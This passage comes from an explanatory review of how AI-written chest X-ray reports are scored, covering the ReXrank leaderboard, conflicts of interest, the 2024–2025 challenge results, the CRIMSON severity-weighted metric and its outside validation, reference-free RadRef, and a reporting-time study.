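and it is zero if nothing matches. In the earlier example, candidate A matches the reference on the effusion and invents a pneumothorax, so a correct reading gives it 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Candidate B is worded differently but has no errors, so it scores 1. BLEU-2, RadGraph F1 and the 2022 RadCliQ all put these two in the wrong order.

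Developers can also use GREEN's list of errors to see what went wrong. But GREEN gives every significant error the same weight, whether it is a missed pneumothorax or a missed small effusion. Both metrics also depend on the language model interpreting the two reports correctly.

### ReXrank

By 2024 there were many report-writing models, and their developers had tested them on different data with different metrics. Rajpurkar's lab set up ReXrank to test them all in the same way. The original leaderboard had 16 models from 10 institutions and four test sets:

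| Test set | Source | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| ReXGradient (private) | 67 US medical sites | 10,000 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 2,347 |
| IU-Xray | Indiana University | 590 |
| CheXpert Plus | Stanford | 200, of which 62 have a findings section |

ReXrank has one ranking for models that write only the findings section and another for those that also write an impression. Its eight metrics are BLEU-2, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity (listed as SembScore), RadGraph F1, RadCliQ-v1, GREEN, FineRadScore and RaTEScore. RaTEScore compares medical terms and accounts for synonyms and negation.

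To enter a model, developers first test it on public data with a script the lab provides. According to the ReXrank website, they then submit the model itself, and the lab runs it on the private set.

The private set is useful because many developers have trained their models on the public collections, which gives those models an advantage there. ReXrank includes two versions of a model called VLCI, one trained on IU-Xray and the other on MIMIC-CXR, and each outscores the other on the collection it was trained on. On IU-Xray, the version trained on that collection scores 1.38 and the other scores 0.91 (higher is better). Testing on private data removes most of this advantage, and drawing the data from 67 sites covers more patients and writing styles. The private set is also large enough to give precise averages, unlike the 62 studies from CheXpert Plus.

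Another weakness of IU-Xray is that a model can do well on it without looking at the image. *RadMatch* (2026) tested the same normal-chest report on all 590 of ReXrank's IU-Xray studies. The report's error score was 0.381, compared with 0.369 for Microsoft's MAIRA-2, a difference well within the margin of error.

The ReXrank leaderboard originally ranked models by the reciprocal of their average RadCliQ-v1, so that higher would be better. This works only if the average is above zero. In *ReXamine-Global*, the candidates averaged −0.61 against the standardised references, which gives a reciprocal of −1.64. ReXrank would therefore have placed these close matches below every model on its list.

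### Who has a stake in the results

MedVersa, the first model to top the leaderboard, comes from Rajpurkar's own lab, as the medical trade publication DOTmed noted when ReXrank launched. The lab also runs the leaderboard and helped develop four of its eight metrics: CheXbert similarity, RadGraph F1, RadCliQ and FineRadScore.

Gradient Health, which supplies medical data for commercial research, provided ReXGradient. The company's founders, Ouwen Huang and Josh Miller, hold equity in it and co-authored *ReXrank*. According to the paper's disclosure, the company did not fund the work and had no role in its design, execution or publication. Rajpurkar co-founded a2z Radiology AI, which develops AI for reading scans.

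None of this implies that the scores are wrong. Anyone can rerun the public tests, and the lab has published unflattering results about its own metrics and models. But outsiders can't check the scores on the private set.

### The 2024–2025 challenge

From 1 December 2024 to 15 March 2025, the lab ran a competition on ReXrank. Five institutions entered eight new models, and the lab compared them with the 16 already on the leaderboard. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved*, which covers models available by March 2025. The co-authors include developers of several competing models, such as MAIRA-2, Libra and CXRMate.

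No model won on every metric. The table gives ReXGradient results for six of the 24, and higher is better in every column.

| | BLEU-2 | RadGraph F1 | 1/RadCliQ-v1 | GREEN | 1/FineRadScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | 0.210 | 0.202 | 1.008 | 0.532 | 0.475 |
| MAIRA-2 | 0.205 | 0.187 | 0.963 | 0.531 | 0.475 |
| Libra | 0.176 | 0.169 | 0.913 | 0.549 | 0.473 |
| CXRMate-ED | 0.202 | 0.187 | 0.872 | 0.518 | 0.472 |
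| MoERad-IU | 0.227 | 0.247 | 1.018 | 0.494 | 0.468 |
| CXRMate | 0.169 | 0.174 | 0.863 | 0.550 | 0.466 |

MoERad-IU came first on BLEU-2, RadGraph F1, RadCliQ and RaTEScore. It came sixth on FineRadScore and eleventh on GREEN, one place below GPT-4V, a general-purpose OpenAI model.

The winner therefore depended on the metric. The original leaderboard ranked models by RadCliQ, which would have put MoERad-IU narrowly ahead of MedVersa. The challenge paper ranks them by FineRadScore, which puts MedVersa level with MAIRA-2 at the top. The lab had a good reason to prefer FineRadScore after *ReXamine-Global*, but the change also favoured its own model, MedVersa.

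The rankings differ even more on IU-Xray, where MedVersa is second on RadCliQ and fourteenth on FineRadScore. CheXpertPlus-MIMIC is eighteenth on RadCliQ and first on FineRadScore.

However, FineRadScore barely separates the leading models. MedVersa's score of 0.475 and MoERad-IU's 0.468 convert back to average severities of 2.11 and 2.14 on the four-point scale. On MIMIC-CXR, 23 of the 24 models have average severities between 2.74 and 2.93. A score based only on the worst line can't distinguish models well when nearly every report contains a fairly serious error.

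At least one row of the results also looks like a mistake. On MIMIC-CXR, CXRMate and the related model CXRMate-RRG24 have identical values to three decimal places on seven of the eight metrics, although their scores differ on the other test sets.

Zhang and colleagues also checked how closely the metrics agree with each other. On IU-Xray, RadCliQ had a correlation of 0.90 with BERTScore and 0.84 with RadGraph F1, as expected, since RadCliQ is calculated partly from those two. GREEN and FineRadScore had a correlation of 0.59 with each other and mostly lower correlations with the older metrics. No radiologist scored the reports, so these figures can't show which metric is right.

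### Normal and abnormal studies

The models did much better on normal X-rays than on abnormal ones. On normal studies, 91.95% of MAIRA-2's reports had no significant error, the highest rate of any model, compared with 89.01% for MedVersa. On abnormal studies, MedVersa led with 43.32%, followed by CXRMate-ED with 43.05% and MAIRA-2 with 41.98%.

A stricter measure counts only reports with no actionable error, meaning no error that would call for a change in the patient's care. On abnormal studies, 13.00% of CXRMate-ED's reports met this standard, compared with 11.70% of MedVersa's and 10.78% of MAIRA-2's.

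Both rates appear to come from FineRadScore's rating of the worst error in each report. The published figures are consistent if "no actionable error" means a worst rating of 1 and "no significant error" means a worst rating of 1 or 2. On abnormal studies, 11.70% of MedVersa's reports would then be rated 1, 31.62% rated 2, and 56.68% rated 3 or 4. These shares match MedVersa's average rating of about 2.53 on those studies if 7% or 8% of the reports are rated 4. MAIRA-2's figures fit the same definitions.

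If so, the rates are a language model's estimates of how far each report differs from one radiologist's account. Some differences are unavoidable because reference reports often mention changes since an earlier X-ray, and the challenge didn't consistently give the models earlier images. There is also no score for a second radiologist to compare with the 43%. According to the paper's abstract, even the top models produce "less than 45% error-free" reports on abnormal cases, but the reports counted in that figure can contain less serious errors.

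The gap between normal and abnormal studies is more convincing than either rate alone, and it helps explain MoERad-IU's results. On normal studies, the model scored best on five metrics, including a reciprocal RadCliQ of 2.061. On abnormal studies, its reciprocal RadCliQ fell to 0.755, and it ranked thirteenth on FineRadScore. A model can gain enough from the stock phrases in normal reports to lead the overall ranking. An overall average doesn't show how a model does on patients with something wrong, who have the most to lose from a bad report.

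### Differences between hospitals

Zhang and colleagues also ranked the models separately at 30 of the 67 sites. MAIRA-2 came first at eight and rarely fell below sixth. MedVersa came first at several but 17th, 19th and 20th at three others. CXRMate ranged from first to 21st.

Some of this variation is probably chance, because the models' overall scores are so close that a small difference at one site can move a model many places in the ranking. The rest could reflect differences in patients, equipment or writing style, and *ReXamine-Global* gives good reason to suspect style. A hospital choosing a model would do better to test the candidates on its own reports than to rely on the national ranking.

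The paper suggests that training on varied data makes models more consistent between sites, and gives MedVersa and MAIRA-2 as examples, with Libra as a contrast. This doesn't fit well with its own finding that Libra is one of the two most consistent models, or with the fact that, according to *ReXrank*, MedVersa learned to write reports from MIMIC-CXR alone.

### The leaderboard in late 2026

Newer models have since overtaken all of these. Microsoft's UniRG-CXR led the leaderboard on 22 January 2026, according to Microsoft's *UniRG*. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reports that scored well on a combination of several metrics. Its high scores on similar metrics are therefore partly a result of that training.

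UniRG-CXR was also trained on part of ReXGradient-160k, a larger collection related to the private test set, ReXGradient. ReXGradient therefore no longer tests how well the model performs on data from an unfamiliar source. Its results on IU-Xray and a private Microsoft dataset are better evidence that it generalises, because it wasn't trained on either.

By December 2026, XONE, from the Chinese company iFLYTEK Healthcare, ranked first on all four test sets for findings sections, according to 新浪科技's *讯飞医疗医学影像大模型获哈佛医学院评测四项第一，超越微软、谷歌* (2026). A longer and openly promotional article, 新智元's *哈佛“刀尖考场”放榜！中国AI力压微软、谷歌，包揽四项冠军* (2026), reports that 126 models were entered and gives scores on CRIMSON, a newer metric from Rajpurkar's lab. On ReXGradient, XONE scored 0.485, Microsoft's CARE-X 0.438 and MAIRA-2 0.391. These can't be compared with the 2025 scores, which used other metrics. Microsoft's *Introducing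 CARE-X* describes CARE-X as a research model that no regulator has cleared for clinical use.

The choice of metric still affects which model looks better. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) tested two versions of a newer model on ReXGradient data. The standard version did better on BLEU and on one of the developers' own measures of clinical accuracy (49.7% to 43.1%). The "plus" version did better on RadGraph F1, RadCliQ and a second form of that accuracy measure (73.0% to 68.9%).

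## Weighting errors by their danger to the patient: CRIMSON and outside tests (2025–2026)

GREEN gives every significant error the same weight, and FineRadScore leaves the severity rating of each error to the language model. CRIMSON, a newer score from Rajpurkar's lab, grades each finding with a written rubric. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) developed the rubric with cardiothoracic radiologists.

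### How CRIMSON works

A large language model, GPT-5.2, reads the two reports, and a fixed formula turns its output into a score. The model first lists the abnormal findings in each report. It skips normal findings because radiologists differ in how many of them they mention. It then gives each abnormal finding a weight:

| Level | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | tension pneumothorax |
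| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | nodule, consolidation, moderate pleural effusion |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | extra rib in the neck, correctly placed tube |
| Expected or benign | 0 | degenerative changes in the spine |

The weight can depend on the patient's age and the reason for the X-ray. Calcium in the aorta is expected in a 75-year-old and has a weight of 0, but in a 25-year-old it may require action and have a weight of 0.5.

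Next, the model compares the lists. A finding can be false (only in the candidate), missing (only in the reference) or matched. For matched findings, the model checks eight attributes, including location, severity, measurements and certainty. An attribute error has a penalty of 0.5 if it could change the patient's treatment, such as naming the wrong lung, and no penalty otherwise, such as writing "tiny" for "small". A measurement error counts only if it is more than 2 mm for a nodule under 6 mm, or more than 4 mm for a larger one.

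Let $w_i$ be the weight of matched finding $i$ and $a_i$ the sum of its attribute penalties. The credit for matched findings is

$$C = \sum_i \frac{w_i^2}{w_i + a_i}$$

Let $F$ be the total weight of the false findings and $W$ the total weight of all findings in the reference. Then

$$\text{CRIMSON} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{C - F}{W} & \text{if } C \ge F \\[2ex] -\dfrac{F - C}{1 + F - C} & \text{if } C < F \end{cases}$$

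Scores range from just above −1 to 1. If the reference has no weighted findings, a candidate with no weighted false findings scores 1.

The zero point is based on radiologists' common practice of starting from a template that describes a normal chest and adding the abnormalities. The unchanged template earns no credit and contains no false findings, so it scores 0 whenever the reference report has an abnormality that matters. Baharoon and colleagues interpret a negative score to mean that a radiologist would probably need more effort to correct the candidate report than to edit the template.

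In the earlier example, both candidates report the small left effusion, but candidate A also falsely reports a pneumothorax. If the effusion has a weight of 0.5 and the pneumothorax a weight of 1, then A has $C = 0.5$ and $F = 1$, and its score is $-0.5/1.5 \approx -0.33$. Candidate B reports nothing false, so it scores 1. CRIMSON correctly ranks B above A, as GREEN does, but it also gives A a lower score than a blank template.

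A wrong detail lowers the score much less than a false finding does. "Large right pleural effusion without pneumothorax" has the wrong size and side, but it still scores 0.33. Baharoon and colleagues argue that partial credit is justified because such a report still draws the radiologist's attention to the abnormality.

Because CRIMSON divides by $W$, a candidate report that misses the reference's only weighted finding scores 0, whether that finding is a tension pneumothorax or an extra rib. The weights therefore compare omissions within one report but not between patients, and a model's average CRIMSON score may not reflect how many of its omissions were dangerous.

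### The lab's own tests

Baharoon and colleagues first tested CRIMSON on ReXVal, the 200 pairs in which six radiologists counted errors. They analysed the candidates in four groups of 50, based on the older score used to select them. The table shows the absolute value of Kendall's tau between each metric and the number of clinically significant errors. The table's error counts are the two LLM-based metrics' raw totals, before any formula converts them into a score.

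| Candidates selected by | CRIMSON | GREEN | CRIMSON error count | GREEN error count | CRIMSON weighted count | RadCliQ-v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert similarity | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

CRIMSON and GREEN each lead in two groups, and so do their plain error counts. Each group has only 50 candidates, so the intervals are wide. CRIMSON's 0.61, for example, has a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.75. ReXVal therefore gives little reason to prefer one metric to the other. GREEN's error count has identical correlations and intervals in the CheXbert and RadGraph groups, so one of those entries may be a copying error.

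Weighting the errors improved CRIMSON's count in all four groups. But the radiologists' totals include only significant errors, and CRIMSON's weights remove the benign ones. That alone could explain the whole improvement, so ReXVal can't show whether the finer distinction between urgent and merely actionable findings helps.

The second test, RadJudge, has 30 cases in ten categories. In each case, three cardiothoracic radiologists agreed on how to rank two or more candidate reports, and a metric passes if it gives the same ranking. If the radiologists considered candidates equivalent, the metric must give them scores within 0.01 of each other. CRIMSON passed all 30 cases, GREEN passed 10, RadCliQ-v1 8, RadGraph F1 5 and BLEU 4.

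This result is weaker than it looks because the team built the test around CRIMSON's own principles. One category tests whether a metric considers the patient's age and the reason for the exam. The other metrics don't, and they all failed all three cases. Another category checks that a metric gives no credit for normal findings, which CRIMSON ignores by design. RadJudge shows that CRIMSON does what its designers intended and that radiologists agree with those intentions in 30 chosen cases.

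Other developers have used tests of this kind. In *RadSEM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 2,448 reports in steps and checked whether their metric's score fell each time. The metric reached a tau of 0.957 with the intended order, far above anything in the table, but that order came from the test's design rather than from radiologists' judgements.

The third test, RadPref, is more informative. It has 100 reference reports from the public ReXGradient-160K collection, each with two candidate reports. Some candidates came from an AI model, some were reports on other patients, and some were reference reports edited by a language model. Three cardiothoracic radiologists rated every candidate from 1 (completely wrong or dangerous) to 5 (equivalent to the reference). The difference between CRIMSON's scores for the two candidates followed the difference between their ratings more closely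 than any other metric's did, and almost as closely as the radiologists agreed with each other.

RadPref also tests the weights. When GPT-5.2 and a radiologist found the same kind of error in the same finding, they chose the same severity level 75% to 82% of the time, depending on the radiologist. Most disagreements were by one level, but that can halve or double an error's weight, or reduce it to zero. A smaller model that hospitals can run on their own computers, a version of Google's MedGemma trained to imitate CRIMSON, agreed 74% to 80% of the time.

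### Why RadCliQ did so badly

In the ReXVal table, RadCliQ-v1's tau is between 0.12 and 0.35, which is surprising because the lab fitted RadCliQ to ReXVal and reported 0.615 on held-out pairs in 2023. In two of the groups, it does worse than RadGraph, BLEU, BERTScore and CheXbert, the four kinds of score it combines.

Splitting the data into groups of 50 doesn't explain this. Smaller groups make each tau less certain, but RadGraph and BERTScore did about as well in these groups as they had on all 200 pairs in 2022.

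The software is a more likely cause. Baharoon and colleagues calculated every score except CRIMSON with the RadEval package. Its developers, Xu and colleagues, describe RadCliQ as hard to replicate. Lower RadCliQ values should be better, but the 2025 RadEval paper treats higher values as better. In its MIMIC-CXR results for findings sections, the model with the best GREEN score also has the highest RadCliQ. The software must have inverted RadCliQ somehow.

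Taking the reciprocal of RadCliQ, as ReXrank did with its averages, could change the size of a tau, while reversing the sign would not. Suppose three candidates have RadCliQ values of −0.5, 0.5 and 2, from best to worst. Their reciprocals are −2, 2 and 0.5, so the best candidate ranks last if higher scores count as better. ReXVal's candidates are close matches to their references, and many probably have negative values. In their current documentation, Xu and colleagues treat lower RadCliQ as better and recommend a minus sign as the "safe inversion".

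The team used RadEval, whose stated direction for RadCliQ has changed, but it is unclear which version they used or whether that version took reciprocals. Running the lab's original RadCliQ code on the same 200 pairs would settle the question. Until then, the low figures are poor evidence against RadCliQ, and its eight passes on RadJudge are uncertain for the same reason.

### Tests by other groups

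The 624 candidates in Xu and colleagues' expert dataset are AI-written, unlike those in ReXVal. The references are 148 findings sections and 60 impressions from three American collections. Each reference has three candidates, one each from CheXagent, MAIRA-2 and a model that the CheXpert Plus developers trained.

Schwartz and colleagues re-analysed ReXVal, comparing only candidate reports for the same X-ray. This matters because longer reports tend to have more errors, so a metric can appear to agree with radiologists just by tracking length. BLEU-4 ranked 70.7% of pairs correctly when the team pooled all the X-rays, but 45.1% when both reports were for the same X-ray, which is slightly worse than guessing.

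In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists judged reports against the images. MedGemma wrote ten reports for each of 97 MIMIC-CXR studies. For each of 12 categories, such as pneumothorax or heart outline, the radiologists recorded whether it was relevant to the patient and whether the report got it right. A report was acceptable if it was correct in every relevant category, and 39.4% of the 970 reports were acceptable.

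The table gives each metric's correlation with the radiologists' judgements, where positive values mean agreement. The first two columns use Kendall's tau and the third uses Spearman correlation, which usually gives larger numbers, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| | ReXVal, same X-ray (Schwartz and colleagues) | AI-written reports against references (Xu and colleagues) | AI-written reports against images (Kontogeorgis and colleagues) |
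|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.480 | – | – |
| GREEN | 0.399 | 0.183 | 0.700 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | – | 0.107 | 0.479 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.284 | 0.011 | 0.372 |
| BERTScore | 0.134 | 0.027 | 0.467 |
| BLEU | −0.093 | −0.034 | 0.273 |
| CheXbert F1 | 0.152 | −0.074 | −0.126 |

GREEN ranks first in both columns without CRIMSON. RadCliQ-v1 ranked second among the 14 metric variants that Kontogeorgis and colleagues compared. They reversed its sign instead of taking its reciprocal, and its high rank under that method fits the idea that software caused its poor results elsewhere.

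The team averaged the scores of the ten reports for each X-ray before calculating GREEN's correlation of 0.700. The figure therefore measures how well GREEN identifies the X-rays that MedGemma handles well, but not whether GREEN can pick the better of two reports on the same X-ray. All the reports came from one model, and the 97 studies were the ones the radiologists had time to finish, not a random sample.

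A metric can be good at detecting one kind of error and still rank whole reports badly. CheXbert F1, which checks whether two reports have the same positive labels, did badly in both tests of AI-written reports, but on Xu and colleagues' data it was among the best at detecting omissions, with a tau of 0.503 within studies, compared with 0.250 for GREEN. None of the metrics reliably tracked false findings in that data.

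In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) tested CRIMSON on the findings sections in Xu and colleagues' dataset. They ran CRIMSON's and GREEN's instructions on the same three general-purpose language models. CRIMSON's tau was 0.20 to 0.26, below GREEN's 0.29 to 0.33. On RaTE-Eval, a second dataset covering nine types of scan, CRIMSON's tau was 0.22 to 0.30 and GREEN's was 0.34 to 0.43.

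These results are weaker evidence against CRIMSON than they seem. None of the three models was GPT-5.2, and Baharoon and colleagues designed the rubric only for chest X-rays. Bologna and colleagues were also introducing a competing metric, VERT, which did better than both.

Their results also show that a metric's agreement with radiologists depends on what the radiologists were asked to do. In Xu and colleagues' dataset, where radiologists counted errors, adding up the errors found using GREEN's instructions gave a tau of 0.51 to 0.56, far better than GREEN's score. On RaTE-Eval, where experts gave each report an overall rating, the same sum had a tau of only 0.19 to 0.25, and GREEN's score did better. An error count measures how much a report got wrong, while GREEN and CRIMSON also account for how much it got right. This difference may explain part of the disagreement between studies.

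The best outside evidence for CRIMSON comes from a second experiment by Schwartz and colleagues, in which two radiologists checked 100 AI-written reports against the images. When ranking pairs of reports by their number of false findings, CRIMSON agreed with the two radiologists 75.8% and 76.0% of the time. GREEN agreed with them 51.6% and 58.7% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Using one radiologist's counts to predict the other's gave 71.0% and 57.5%. CRIMSON was less accurate on omissions, agreeing with one radiologist 63.1% of the time and with the other 49.2%.

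### When the reference report is wrong

All the metrics described so far assume that the reference report is right. In Kontogeorgis and colleagues' study, radiologists judged the original reports by the same rules as the AI-written ones and found 30 of the 97 unacceptable. The rate might be lower for complete reports, because the radiologists judged the findings sections without the impressions. Even so, it is high enough to affect any score that relies on a reference.

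An incomplete reference report can lead a metric to penalize a correct candidate and reward a wrong one. If the radiologist overlooked an effusion and described the chest as normal, CRIMSON gives −0.33 to a candidate that correctly reports the effusion, assuming a weight of 0.5, and a perfect 1 to a candidate that also misses it. Comparing the two texts better cannot fix this, because the missing information is only in the image.

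Schwartz and colleagues' own metric, RadRef, compares the report with the image instead. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, estimates the probability $p$ that each of 69 findings is present. A second model records whether the report asserts the finding, denies it or doesn't mention it. Before weighting, the report earns

$$\begin{cases} p - \tfrac{3}{4} & \text{if it asserts the finding} \\ \tfrac{1}{4} - p & \text{if it denies the finding} \\ 0 & \text{if it does not mention the finding} \end{cases}$$

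An assertion therefore earns credit only when the model is more than 75% confident that the finding is present. RadRef gives more weight to findings relevant to the reason for the exam, then divides the total by the highest possible score for a report on that image.

In one of the paper's examples, the model assigns a probability of 0.80 to a pleural effusion and 0.36 to a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs). The radiologist's report mentions a possible effusion, which RadRef treats as an assertion and scores at 0.05 before weighting. MAIRA-2's report scores 0 for omitting the effusion and -0.39 for asserting the widening. Over all findings, the radiologist's report scores 0.20 and MAIRA-2's scores 0.04.

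RadRef does not use the reference report. On ReXVal, it correctly ranked 73.1% of pairs of reports on the same X-ray, excluding pairs to which it gave equal scores, compared with 73.9% for GREEN and 76.9% for CRIMSON. RadRef did slightly better than both on omissions, but by less than the margin of error.

But RadRef is subject to the vision-language model's mistakes instead of the radiologist's. When the team swapped the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma for a 4-billion-parameter version, agreement fell to 43.3%. Under the standard version, 23.4% of radiologists' reports on a separate set of 500 studies scored below zero, which is lower than an empty report would score. RadRef also ignores which side a finding is on, how severe it is and whether it has changed.

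Radiologists' judgments aren't a fixed standard either, even when they look at the images. Schwartz and colleagues had two readers rank the radiologist's report and the AI-written one for each X-ray by omissions, and the two readers' rankings had a tau of only 0.386 with each other. A metric that disagrees with one reader may agree with another, so a test with only one or two readers can't separate the metric's errors from the readers' errors.

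### Editing time and patient care

CRIMSON's zero point implies that a draft scoring below 0 should take a radiologist more effort to correct than a normal template. In Schwartz and colleagues' results on 150 studies, CRIMSON gave an empty report a better score than MAIRA-2's report 54.7% of the time, counting ties as half. Under GREEN, the figure was 10.7%. If CRIMSON is right, radiologists would often be better off without MAIRA-2's draft, but neither study timed anyone editing one.

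*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* measured reporting time in a study of 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. Two junior radiologists reported on each patient's images, one starting from a draft by the AI system, Janus-Pro-CXR, and the other working alone. Those with drafts took an average of 120.6 seconds, compared with 147.6 for those without, and experts rated their reports higher (4.36 against 4.12).

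The drafts didn't have to be better than the junior radiologists' own reports to help. Three or more of the expert evaluators preferred the unedited AI draft in only 30.4% of comparisons. A score for the draft alone could therefore be a poor guide to how much the draft helps.

The team reported RadGraph F1 and other automatic scores separately, on older X-rays, and did not relate them to the time saved. The trial included only one AI system, so its results can't show whether a higher-scoring model would have saved more time. It also did not measure patients' health outcomes. To test CRIMSON's prediction directly, researchers would need to have radiologists edit drafts with a wide range of scores, then compare the editing time with the time needed to fill in a normal template for the same patients.
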